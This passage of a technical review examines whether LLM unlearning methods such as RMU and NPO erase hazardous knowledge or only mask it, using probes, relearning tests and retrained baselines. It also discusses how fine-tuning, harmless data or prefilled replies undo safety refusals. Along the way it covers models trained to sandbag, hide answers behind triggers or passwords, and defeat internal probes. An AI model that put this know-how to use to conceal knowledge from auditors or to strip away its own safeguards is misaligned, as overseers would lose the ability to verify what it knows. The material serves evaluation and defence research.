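ATU, RSV and Obliviate barely changed the model. RMU changed it slightly more on the forget set than on the neighbouring text, and its variant Adaptive RMU did the reverse, so the two fall into different classes. But the uncertainty on the neighbouring text was more than one percentage point for both, so they may not really differ. Ataee and Triantafillou add that a large change shows that the model's structure has changed, but does not show that the knowledge is gone.

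RMU's perplexity is better evidence on this than its class. If the original model had a perplexity of 10 on the forget texts, RMU would have raised it to about 100,000, close to the 128,000 or so that Llama would get by guessing at random among all its tokens. A model that had never read about virology would still know English grammar and common words, so it would predict a virology paper far better than that. RMU's model therefore breaks down when it reads about the subject, rather than behaving like a model that never learned it. This is the same trigger-like disturbance as before. Perplexity also rose about 100-fold on text from the same field that the model was supposed to retain.

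### Methods that give back less

Some newer methods leave less knowledge to recover. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) attributes part of the problem to training that targets general representations, which the model uses for many subjects. CIR filters these out before calculating each change to the weights, so that the change affects only what is specific to the unlearned facts.

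*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) tested CIR in several combinations by fine-tuning each model on some of the forgotten facts and measuring its accuracy on the rest. With RMU and CIR, accuracy on cybersecurity questions rose from 28.0% to 50.5%, so much of the knowledge remained. With a different base method, CIR and one further add-on, accuracy on biology questions rose from 22.8% to 26.4%, barely above guessing, and the model kept an MMLU score of 64.5%. The two results cover different subjects, so they don't fairly compare the methods. But the second is roughly what erasure should produce on this test, and none of the six models in the LessWrong experiments came close to it.

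A model might also resist relearning because the training has made it bad at learning anything. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) checked for this with an add-on called UMU. Adding UMU to RMU on Llama-3.2-3B reduced how much WMDP knowledge returned after fine-tuning, whether on the forgotten material or on harmless data. The model also got better at learning a new task, sorting news articles by topic, so a general inability to learn doesn't explain the lower recovery.

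## Tests that tell masking from erasure

Other tests of unlearning can be as ambiguous as slow relearning, so researchers need to use several and try each one on cases where they already know whether the knowledge is still there. If a test recovers facts that it couldn't have supplied, the facts were in the model. Failing to recover them is usually less conclusive, because the test may have been too weak.

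### Reading the internal state

The test that takes the least compute is to run the model without changing it and probe its residual stream for the answer. The probe's score needs a baseline, and the natural one is its score on questions the model can't answer.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, borrowed the design from forensics. In the Concealed Information Test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger response to the one the suspect recognises. Dingeto's version, Probe of Internal Recognition (PIR), does the same with the options of a multiple-choice question:

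$$w = \operatorname{average}_{q}\Big(x_{q,\,\text{correct}} - \operatorname{average}_{\text{distractors}}\; x_{q,\,j}\Big), \qquad r_j = x_j \cdot w$$

Here $x_{q,j}$ is the residual vector at the last token of option $j$ in question $q$, at one chosen layer. The average covers questions that the model answers correctly in a setting with no incentive to hide answers, so $w$ is the direction that separates right options from wrong ones. On a new question, PIR picks the option with the highest score $r_j$. If the four options score 0.4, 2.1, 0.7 and 0.3, PIR picks the second, even if the model answers with the fourth. Ten known questions were enough to fit a working direction for Google's gemma-2-9b.

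Dingeto told eight models from five families to answer wrongly, and PIR picked the right option 70–87% of the time. On questions the models didn't know, it did so 28–40% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. (A question counted as known only if the model got it right in every rotation of the options, so some "unknown" items may have been partly known.) Most of the other results come from gemma-2-9b:

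| Model | PIR picks the right option | Same, for unknown items |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer wrongly unless a trigger is present | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Trained to imitate a weaker model | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Locked with a password by other researchers | 0.93 | About 0.30 |
| Circuit-broken (trained to derail its internal vectors) | 0.90 | About 0.30 |
| Unlearned with RMU | 0.39, down from 0.85 | 0.35 |
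| Qwen2.5-7B, biology unlearned with RMU | 0.36, down from 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, biology unlearned with NPO | 0.38, down from 0.85 | 0.35 |

Dingeto's main range for trained concealment, 0.85 to 0.93, leaves out the model that imitated a weaker one, which is arguably the most realistic of the four. The fall after unlearning wasn't always complete. In Zephyr-7B, the figure for biology fell from 0.91 to 0.46 with RMU and 0.51 with NPO. Unlearning one subject could also lower the figure for another. When Dingeto unlearned only cybersecurity in gemma-2-9b, the figure for biology fell from 0.91 to 0.68.

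The signal was strongest at layer 24, in the middle of gemma-2-9b, and fell back towards the baseline in the late layers, so someone who read only those late layers would have missed it.

When there are only two options, a probe can score well just by detecting the model's reply and choosing the other option. One such probe scored 98.5% but fell to chance when Dingeto fitted it on honest runs and tested it on dishonest ones. PIR, which has more than two options, passed the same test.

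An auditor without an answer key can use PIR to flag suspicious replies. Dingeto subtracts the score of the option the model chose from the highest score. A large gap suggests that the model internally identifies one answer but outputs another. For the model with a trigger, a randomly chosen hidden answer had a larger gap than a randomly chosen unknown one 72% of the time, a modest improvement on the 65% for a detector that used only the model's outputs. The internal reading helped most when a model gave its wrong answers confidently.

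PIR fails on a model trained to defeat it. Dingeto trained a model to answer correctly with a trigger, answer wrongly without it, and keep the right option from standing out internally. Without the trigger, PIR scored 0.34 against a baseline of 0.31, and a more flexible probe that used several layers did no better. Yet the model picked the right option only 11% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must still have been computing the answer somewhere. Dingeto also points out that PIR can't distinguish knowledge that training erased from knowledge the model never had.

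### Invented people as certain unknowns

It is hard to be sure that a model doesn't know a fact, because the fact may appear somewhere in its training data. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using 100 questions about invented authors, taken from the TOFU benchmark, as its unknown items. Its known items are 96 questions about Harry Potter. All ten models in the study scored 0% on the TOFU questions.

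For each question $q_i$, they make a copy $a_i$ with the identifying names replaced, and subtract its internal vector from the original's:

$$\Delta v_i = h(q_i) - h(a_i)$$

The subtraction removes most of the effect of the wording and leaves the effect of the name. If the model contains information about the subject, the differences should point in similar directions across questions. Peleg and colleagues average the differences within batches of questions and measure scatter as 1 minus the average squared cosine similarity between batches, which is 0 when all the batches agree. Scatter was higher for the invented authors in all ten models, by 0.69 on average.

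Missing knowledge may not explain the whole gap. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while the TOFU questions cover 200 authors. Questions about several people might scatter more than questions about one subject, even in a model that had learned about all of them. Questions about a single invented world would be a fairer comparison.

The measure is also harder to interpret after unlearning. Peleg and colleagues used five methods to make three models unlearn Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare, then tried to recover the knowledge. More scatter correlated with less recovery when they put examples in the prompt (−0.51). On related measures, more scatter correlated with more recovery when they steered the models' internal vectors (+0.48) or searched for an adversarial string of tokens (+0.45). They suggest that prompting needs one coherent direction while the other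 attacks can exploit many, but they haven't tested this. Until someone does, a scattered reading in an unlearned model isn't good evidence of erasure.

Erasure should bring a probe's accuracy down to chance, and accuracy well below chance means that the signal has flipped rather than disappeared. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a small model to hide its memorised passages from a probe. A newly fitted probe then had 0% accuracy on held-out passages. Reversing its answers gives 100% accuracy, so the information was all still there.

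### Changing the internal state

To test whether gemma-2-9b uses $w$, Dingeto added it to the residual stream at the tokens of a wrong option, on questions the model could answer correctly. The model then chose that option with a probability of 0.189, compared with 0.005 for random directions. Adding the direction that makes the option's letter more likely in the output had no effect. So gemma-2-9b does use the direction PIR reads, although it usually did not choose the wrong option. An ablation did not establish that the model needs this direction, and the model may have other ways of choosing an answer.

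A probe can detect information that has little effect on a model's behaviour. Pythia-70M can recite a common software licence almost word for word, and Rupa and Andy found a direction that separates passages it has memorised from paraphrases of them. When they removed the direction at one layer, the probe's advantage over its baseline at that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model kept reciting. The probability of each memorised token fell by at most about 11% on average. An auditor who checked only the probe after removing the direction might have wrongly concluded that the passages were gone.

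A test can also make the opposite mistake, by adding the missing knowledge to the model and then detecting it. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers that had to forget a class such as birds. The test copied the original model's bird features, amplified tenfold, into the unlearned model and checked whether it recognised birds again. With most methods it did, but so did a model that had been retrained without any birds. That model's accuracy on birds rose from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer.

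Jang and colleagues conclude that the retrained model still had bird features from an earlier stage, because retraining started from a model pretrained on a very large image collection. They may be right, but the test injects the features it is meant to detect, so the injection itself might produce a high score. It doesn't do so in every model, since the score stayed at 0% for one method that resets whole layers. Running the same test on a model that had never seen a bird at any stage would distinguish between the two explanations.

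An intervention that is the same for every question can't supply the answers. Examples are the resets that unlocked sandbagging models and the direction that Shone and Dunlap removed from unlearned models. Random directions are still a necessary control. In *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, random and matched directions restored no significant amount of biology knowledge, which makes the recovery from the real direction more convincing.

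### Relearning from independent facts

Fine-tuning is a stronger test than reading or steering because it can change any weight. But the model also learns during fine-tuning, so if it relearns a fact after seeing that fact again, we can't tell how much of it was there before.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 and not in 1948. If unlearning really removed the date, the final weights would look no different in that world. In the language of information theory, the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ and the answer $Y$ share no information:

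$$I\big(U(\theta);\, Y\big) = 0$$

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so researchers approximate it with a test. They randomly split a set of unlearned facts into $T$ and $V$, fine-tune the model on $T$, and test it on $V$.

The fine-tuning facts in $T$ must not reveal the test facts in $V$. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, for instance, doesn't help anyone work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. If fine-tuning on the first fact also brings back the second, the second must still have been in the weights, and the fine-tuning only reversed whatever was hiding it. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) also assumes that the relearning data contains no direct information about the test questions.

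Real benchmarks often break this rule. Some WMDP questions are near-duplicates, and others use the same template with different numbers. Deeb and Roger filtered the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions down to 785. They also used dates of twentieth-century events, a general-knowledge exam divided by subject, and random birth years for fictional people.

They applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to Llama 3 8B, keeping only versions that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other material. They unlearned from plain text but fine-tuned and tested with multiple-choice questions. Their measure of success was

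$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model, after fine-tuning on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model, after fine-tuning on } T}$$

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. The rate is relative to the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning, although it is often reported as relative to its accuracy before fine-tuning. It also includes correct guesses. If the original scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, but a model that knew nothing would still score 25% by guessing. Counting only accuracy above 25%, the share recovered would be 83%.

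A model that had never seen the invented birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy on some of them after fine-tuning on the others, so the fine-tuning doesn't by itself teach the missing birthdays. To check the test on a model that certainly held the knowledge, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays using only the first half of its layers. They then froze those layers and trained only the second half to unlearn the birthdays. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and fine-tuning on some of them brought accuracy on the others back to 83%.

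After ordinary unlearning, the birthdays were harder to recover than the pretrained facts with two of the three methods. Recovery with those two was below 35%, close to what a model that never learned the birthdays might score, but it was still high with RMU. The model had learned the birthdays in a short fine-tuning run, and Deeb and Roger suspect that such knowledge is superficial and easier to remove. Unlearning methods may therefore look better in tests on newly taught facts than they would on knowledge from pretraining.

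This result was also fragile. In an early version of the dataset, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and fine-tuning did recover the information. Prompted by a reviewer's question, Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, and most of the recovery disappeared.

### When fine-tuning or prompting teaches the answer

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that many relearning tests unintentionally teach the model new information. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU, on some multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on the remaining questions improved significantly, even though it couldn't have known the answers beforehand. The questions evidently contained patterns that gave some answers away. A researcher who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model would probably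 have mistaken it for recovered knowledge.

Prompts can carry information too. One well-known attack adds 100 optimised tokens to every question. Feng and colleagues calculate that with a vocabulary of 32,000 such a string can hold about

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

The attack reached 55% accuracy on fewer than 1,300 four-option questions, which by one estimate takes about 1,430 bits of information about the answers. The attack string could in principle have contained that information, but the attackers optimised it on fewer than ten questions, so it is hard to see where most of the answers would have come from. I think the calculation shows that researchers should limit the length of such strings, but it is weak evidence that this one supplied the knowledge.

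Results can also depend on whether a test scores the letter of the answer or its wording. After fine-tuning, unlearned models regained the original model's accuracy when Feng and colleagues scored the letter, but not when they scored the wording. This difference was clearest in NPO models. Shone and Dunlap, however, had found more surviving knowledge by switching from letters to wording. Neither format always reveals more, so a careful test includes both.

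Deeb and Roger's main result holds despite these objections. Their filtering and their control on invented birthdays address leaked answers, and a recovery rate of 88% is far higher than leaks produced in that control. But the objections do mean that a relearning score needs its own control, ideally a model that never had the knowledge and goes through exactly the same fine-tuning.

Deeb and Roger add that failing the test is more informative than passing it. If training hid each fact in a different part of the model, fine-tuning on some facts might never uncover the rest.

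### Comparison with a model that never had the material

A model trained without the forget set shows what erasure should look like on every test. This comparison exposed hidden knowledge most clearly in the bilingual model described at the start, which relearned Korean much faster than the oracle it imitated. Lee and colleagues found the difference at every learning rate they tried. Rupa and Andy got a similar result with a probe. They trained a model that had memorised some secrets to copy a teacher that had never memorised them. The model stopped reciting the secrets, but the probe still scored 0.922 on it, compared with at most 0.661 on the teacher.

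Models with identical outputs can respond differently to training because they compute those outputs differently. For example, models A and B might each multiply an internal number by a weight. A's internal number is 1 and its weight is 2, while B's internal number is 2 and its weight is 1, so both output 2. A gradient step changes the weight in proportion to the internal number, so the output changes in proportion to the square of that number. If the step raises A's output by 0.1, it raises B's by 0.4. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove a general version of this for a model's final layer. If two models agree on every output but represent the examples differently, a single gradient step on that layer can make their outputs differ.

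They also show that matching a retrained model can require more than removing the targeted knowledge. In one of their constructions, a model trained on all the data relies on an easy shortcut, but a model retrained without a tiny fraction of that data learns a feature the original never had. An unlearned model could therefore have lost all the targeted knowledge and still differ from a retrained one.

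Retraining a large model for each test costs too much, so Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, used small models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. For each of 45 combinations of model and random seed, they taught the model invented facts, then repeated the training without the facts to be forgotten.

The usual comparison with the retrained model favors masking, because researchers normally test both models on the same phrasings they used in unlearning. Candidates that looked adequate on this test still retained the facts under other phrasings. On new paraphrases, they scored 2.82 nats better than a model that had never learned the facts would, a factor of about 17 in probability.

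Retraining isn't an exact standard either. When Yang and Yeung retrained the same model again, its scores on individual facts typically shifted by up to 0.93 nats, so smaller differences between an unlearned model and a retrained one may be noise.

They also propose a test for developers who have no retrained model. It compares the forgotten facts with similar invented facts that nobody ever taught the model. For each fact, it takes the model's prediction error and subtracts the base model's:

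$$\Delta = \text{error of the unlearned model} - \text{error of the base model}$$

If $\Delta$ is consistently lower for the forgotten facts than for the untaught ones, the model retains some information about them. The test rejected all 45 models that had learned the facts and not been through unlearning, and accepted 44 of the 45 retrained models.

A test like this can't reject any candidate if it uses too few facts. With four forgotten facts and four untaught ones, there are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight score lowest, so even a perfect separation would happen by chance 1 time in 70. Yang and Yeung compared up to 20 candidates at a time and needed odds of 1 in 400, so the test could not have rejected any of them. With 16 untaught facts, there are 4,845 ways to choose the lowest four, and the test rejected 498 of 820 candidates. Adding untaught facts takes almost no compute,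 because the model only has to process them.

Passing this test doesn't prove erasure. Only 28% of the candidates that passed were close enough to the level of a model that had never learned the material to count as equivalent. In another trial, Yang and Yeung subtracted 10 from the scores of the forgotten answers and left the rest of the model alone. This mask passed every test that only involved running the model in 12 of the 45 cases. Reading the layers before the subtraction would have revealed it.

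### Why one test finds erasure and another finds the knowledge

The results for PIR and for relearning seem to contradict each other. Dingeto reports that RMU reduces recognition to the level of unknown items and calls this erasure, while Deeb and Roger report that relearning restores at least 88% of the accuracy. Both tested a version of Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU, apparently the same published one. Dingeto found that recognition had roughly halved, and Deeb and Roger recovered most of the lost accuracy. According to Feng and colleagues, earlier researchers raised an RMU version of Zephyr from 29.9% to 62.4% on biology with five fine-tuning examples, compared with 64.4% for the original model.

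Most of the conflict comes from how "erased" is defined. Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back while the weights stay fixed, and doesn't dispute that fine-tuning can restore it. In this report's terms, that definition covers both dormant and erased knowledge. RMU scrambles the residual stream on the forbidden subject, so PIR can't detect the knowledge there. But RMU leaves the later layers' weights in place, and the answers return once fine-tuning stops the scrambling. A password-locked model computes the right option during the forward pass but doesn't output it. This is suppression, and PIR detects it.

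PIR therefore distinguishes suppressed knowledge from dormant or erased knowledge, and a relearning test with a never-trained control can then distinguish dormant from erased.

Some disagreement remains. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do poorly on RMU models that people have jailbroken with prompts alone. Under Dingeto's criterion, knowledge that a prompt can recover isn't erased, so PIR's low reading for those models would be a false negative. It may also be a false negative for the RMU model that regained much of its biology knowledge when the experimenter ablated one direction, though that involved editing internal vectors rather than prompting.

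The findings on NPO are harder to reconcile. Shone and Dunlap report that answers in NPO models seemed to form partway through the layers and then drop near the output. PIR reads the middle layers and should have detected this, but it detected almost nothing on Qwen2.5-7B. The two analyses used different checkpoints and subjects, and PIR reads the vectors at the options, not at the position where the model replies. Nobody has yet run both on the same NPO model.

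### Combining the results

Suppose a company trains a model on 800 confidential facts, none of which can be guessed from the others, and then applies an unlearning method to all of them. It also trains a matching model that never saw the facts. The company sets aside 200 of the facts for testing with four-option questions. The unlearned model answers 27% of the questions correctly.

On facts that neither model ever saw, PIR picks the right option 32% of the time. After fine-tuning on the other 600 facts, the never-trained model scores 30% on the test questions and the original model scores 82%. With those figures fixed, the table gives five sets of results that the unlearned model might produce:

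| PIR picks the right option | Score after ablating one shared direction | Score after fine-tuning on the other 600 facts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 74% | 79% | Suppressed |
| 33% | 70% | 76% | Dormant, blocked by a disturbance common to all the questions |
| 33% | 28% | 68% | Dormant |
| 33% | 28% | 31% | Probably erased |
| 80% | 28% | 31% | Masked, and the fine-tuning test missed it |

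Say the company gets 33%, 28% and 68%. The PIR result is within a point of the baseline, and so is the change after ablation, which is well within the error for 200 questions. If the company had stopped there, it might have announced that the facts were gone. The relearning result shows that they aren't. The share of the knowledge that returned, counting from the never-trained model, is

$$\frac{68 - 30}{82 - 30} = 73\%$$

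If fine-tuning had produced 31%, erasure would be the best explanation, but the company should still check that its test can find hidden knowledge. It could teach the model new facts, hide them the way Deeb and Roger did, and see whether the same fine-tuning brings them back. The company should also compare the PIR score in the last row with the never-trained model's. If PIR scored around 80% there too, the right options would be recognisable from their wording, and the high score would not be evidence of what the unlearned model knows.

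## How easily fine-tuning, pruning and prompting undo safety training

A masked answer is still in the weights, so it should be easier to restore than an erased one. A little fine-tuning often does undo safety training, possibly because the later layers were only suppressing the answer. But most experiments examine either the layers or how quickly the unwanted behavior returns. Researchers have to measure both together to find out whether masking predicts fragility or just occurs in the same models.

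### A wrapper around an intact skill

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied small models whose skills they could define exactly. In one experiment, they trained a model to count a given letter in a string, nearly always the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count the letter b, using strings that contained exactly one more b than a. The model learned, roughly, to count the a's and add one, which gives the right answer for every such string. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper.

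Linear probes could still read the number of a's from the intermediate layers, and pruning 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count them. When retrained on its original task, the model reached perfect accuracy after about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had started out counting b's. Fine-tuning with a larger learning rate sometimes damaged the original skill instead of only adding a wrapper over it.

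Counting a's was still useful to this model, just as the Taboo models needed their secret word to write hints. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment. They trained models to write children's stories, some with plot twists, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. One of these models and a control model that had never seen a twist both started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of training to write twists, the fine-tuned model included them in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. The fine-tuned model had kept something that helped it learn to write twists faster, although it initially wrote them no more often than the control.

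### Matched refusals with different histories

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, looked for such a difference in chat models that refuse harmful requests, and measured both the internal traces and the later relapse. They used Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They gave one copy of each model safety training on 1,000 examples. They trained another copy on harmful replies to the same 1,000 requests before giving it the same safety training. They ran this three times for each size. Afterwards, both copies gave harmful replies to fewer than 0.5% of 320 test requests on average, so nobody could have told them apart by their refusals.

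The researchers then gave the models 800 harmful requests and applied the Jacobian lens at the first token of each reply and a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. At each layer they took the lens's 20 highest-ranked tokens. A separate language model, blind to which copy the tokens came from, judged how many named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it that fitted the request. Tokens that indicated only danger or caution did not count. Excluding them partly answers the objection that a model has to recognise harm to refuse it.

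If $C_p$ is the count at point $p$, the contrast for one request and one layer is

$$H = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{p=1}^{4} C_p^{\text{exposed}} \;-\; \frac{1}{4}\sum_{p=1}^{4} C_p^{\text{direct}}$$

where "exposed" is the copy with the harmful history. If its four counts are 1, 0, 2 and 1, and the other copy's are 1, 0, 1 and 1, then $H$ = 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

For the 4-billion-parameter model, the contrast averaged 0.106 across layers between 45% and 90% of the network's depth. That is about one extra hazardous token for every nine or ten lists of 20. The contrast was near zero at the first layer and peaked at 0.255 near the middle, though chance probably inflates the peak a little because it is the largest of 39 layer readings. For the other two model sizes, the average was about 0.07. In the largest model, the contrast was negative for two of the eight hazard categories, cyber abuse and hate.

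A human audit of 700 request–token pairs supports part of the scoring. Two people rated 100 of the pairs and agreed on 94% of them under a lenient rule, and the main annotator confirmed 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms. But the annotators judged only whether a token was a concrete hazard. Only the language model classified tokens as a means of harm or a recognition of harm, and the contrast depends on that distinction.

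The measured contrast also depends on the lens. Yang and colleagues compared lenses in one run per model size. With the plain logit lens, there was no contrast in the smallest model (−0.006). In the 4-billion-parameter model, the contrast was larger with a Jacobian lens fitted to the original model, before either kind of training, than with each copy's own lens (0.302 compared with 0.121). This gap is consistent with a lens fitted after safety training absorbing some of the suppression, but other differences between the lenses could also explain it.

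### From traces to relapse

Next, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned both copies on harmful replies and measured how often they gave harmful answers. The last two columns subtract each copy's starting rate:

| Model size | Average contrast in hazardous tokens | Harmful replies after 200 examples, direct copy | Same, exposed copy | Extra rise in exposed copy, 200 examples | Extra rise, 800 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
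| 0.5 billion | 0.072 | 18.5% | 25.4% | 6.7 points | 7.0 points |
| 4 billion | 0.106 | 32.9% | 44.8% | 12.1 points | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 0.066 | 43.3% | 47.3% | 4.1 points | 5.0 points |

The exposed copies relapsed faster at first in all three model sizes. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the difference was clear after 200 examples and gone after 800. In the largest model, results varied by 7 or 8 points between runs, so a 4.1-point difference is weak evidence by itself.

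The three model sizes rank in the same order on both measures, with the 4-billion-parameter model first and the largest model last. But three items would match by chance one time in six, and the contrasts for the smallest and largest models are almost equal. Yang and colleagues designed a better test, which uses 400 held-out requests to check whether larger internal contrasts go with faster relapse across 72 combinations of training run and hazard category. They report no result from it, so the study shows that traces and fragility occur together but doesn't establish that one predicts the other.

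The copies without the harmful history also became harmful quickly. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the direct copy's rate of harmful replies rose from 0.2% to 32.9% after 200 examples. The exposed copy's history added only about 12 percentage points, so most of the fragility was present without the extra traces, whatever those reflect.

The training history may also have caused the traces and the relapse separately. The researchers did not remove the traces to test whether relapse slowed. The exposed copies had already learned to give harmful replies, so they might have relearned this faster even if the hazardous words played no part. At later points in a reply, each copy was also processing its own text, and slightly different refusals could activate slightly different words inside the model.

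The training history is also artificial, since developers do not normally train a model on 1,000 harmful replies just before safety training. The three Qwen1.5 models tested are small and old. The result still shows that a refusal test can miss differences that affect how a model responds to later training.

### Relapse without a hidden answer

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) used the same three steps without looking inside the models. A model was trained towards a behaviour, trained back until its score was close to the original, and then trained towards the behaviour again. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the model changed in the third. This happened with safe replies, misaligned replies, and positive and negative film reviews. A faster return is therefore not specific to dangerous knowledge, and DangerLens may have measured one case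 of a general effect of earlier training.

Their theory also links fragility to how varied the safety training was. In its simplest version, the pull away from safe replies depends on

$$\sum_i \tilde{p}_i^{\,2}$$

where $\tilde{p}_i$ is the probability of token $i$ at a given position, counting only safe replies. If every refusal starts with the same token, the sum at that position is 1. If refusals start with ten different tokens equally often, it is 0.1. As the theory predicts, models trained on a single refusal template lost their safety faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when the comparison started from equally safe behaviour. The researchers present this as consistent with their theory, since they could not measure the forces themselves in large models. The experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning.

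Another explanation is the amount of training data. *Language models resist alignment*, by Ji and colleagues, argues that models tend to return towards their pretrained behaviour. As *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises it, this tendency grows with the size of a dataset, and pretraining datasets are far larger than safety datasets. Neither explanation requires the unwanted answer to form in one layer and disappear in a later one, so if either is right, safety training could be easy to undo even without late suppression.

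### Harmless data and the last layers

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra safety training until they answered none of the harmful test requests. They then fine-tuned the models on 100 ordinary instructions and responses. Harmful replies rose from 0% to 85.7% in one Llama version and to 72.4% in the corresponding Qwen version.

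The Llama model also lost 14 points on MMLU, so general damage may explain part of its collapse. That is less plausible for Qwen, which lost only 3 points.

Guo and colleagues used the logit lens to compare refusal words with words that begin a compliant reply. At the first position of the reply, they calculated

$$m_\ell = \max_{\text{refusal words}} z_\ell \;-\; \max_{\text{compliance words}} z_\ell$$

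where $z_\ell$ is a word's score at layer $\ell$. Before the harmless fine-tuning, the margin became positive in the late layers of a Llama version with more safety training. Afterwards, the refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance words rose earlier and higher. The refusal had become the answer that forms partway through and loses.

They conclude that fine-tuning left the safety representations intact but disrupted their connection to the output. Their patching experiment adds little to this and cannot show that the last layer caused the change. Putting the safe model's last-layer vector into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the margin. But only the final rescaling and unembedding come after that vector, so patching it would transfer almost any difference between two models.

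They also found that the probability of a refusal became 11.2 times as sensitive to small changes in the last layer's MLP weights, compared with 1.2 times for answers to science questions. Some increase would follow automatically, because their measure uses the slope of the log-probability of a refusal, which is close to zero when a refusal is almost certain and steeper when it is not. That alone wouldn't explain why the increase was concentrated in the last layers.

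Safety was easy to restore. Training on ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful replies back to 0%, and starting the reply with "I'm sorry" lowered it from 85.7% to 34.9% without any training. Guo and colleagues take the second result as a sign that the model's safety representations survived, because the model learns nothing about safety from the phrase. However, base models that never had safety training respond to such phrases in much the same way.

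### Depth in layers and depth in tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of their test requests. When they started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. People rarely write an apology like that and then provide what they just declined to give, so the model had already learned in pretraining how a refusal continues, and safety training only had to make the opening more likely.

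Safety training seems to mostly change the first few tokens of a model's reply. Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of base models and their safety-trained versions at each position in harmful replies. The two differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that. They call this shallow safety alignment.

"Shallow" here refers to position in the reply, not to layers. A model uses all of its layers to produce the first token of a reply, so safety training could change that token through any of them. The toxicity experiments in GPT-2, for example, found small changes in many layers. Suppression in the last layer could also operate at every token of a long reply. Qi and colleagues compared outputs, so their result doesn't show which layers changed.

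The probability of a whole harmful reply is a product:

$$P(\text{reply}) = P(\text{opening}) \times P(\text{rest} \mid \text{opening})$$

Suppose the opening of a harmful reply has a probability of 0.5, and the rest has a probability of 0.8 given that opening. The whole reply then has a probability of 0.4. If safety training lowers the probability of the opening to 0.001 and changes nothing else, the probability of the whole reply falls to 0.0008. But if the opening does appear, the rest still has a probability of 0.8.

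Any jailbreak that gets a model past its usual refusal opening can therefore lead to a harmful answer without restoring any knowledge. When the model starts a refusal, it has not yet computed the details of the answer, and it computes them once the preceding text makes them relevant. The jailbreak would work even if no layer had suppressed anything.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and the rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six weight updates. Fine-tuning changed the probabilities of the first few tokens most.

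A model writing a harmful reply may still have the information it needs to stop, even late in the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the chat markers that normally introduce a reply into the middle of one. The model's internal vectors at those markers clearly separated harmful text from harmless text, and did so more clearly further into the reply. The vectors at the reply's own words gave a much weaker signal.

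### Why training concentrates on the opening

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes the pattern to what the base model can already do. Supervised fine-tuning pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If a base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.01 as the first token, the push is 0.99. Once the refusal is under way and the model gives the next token a probability of 0.9, the push is only 0.1.

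Lyu and colleagues prove that if the model gives the next token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, the gradient of the next-token probabilities is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ limits how strongly the weights affect the scores. With $\epsilon$ = 0.02, the gradient limit is 0.2$C$. But the probabilities they measured in Llama models levelled off at around 0.5, where the gradient limit is $C$, too loose to be useful. The measurements support the idea that later tokens give a weaker signal, but they don't meet the theorem's conditions.

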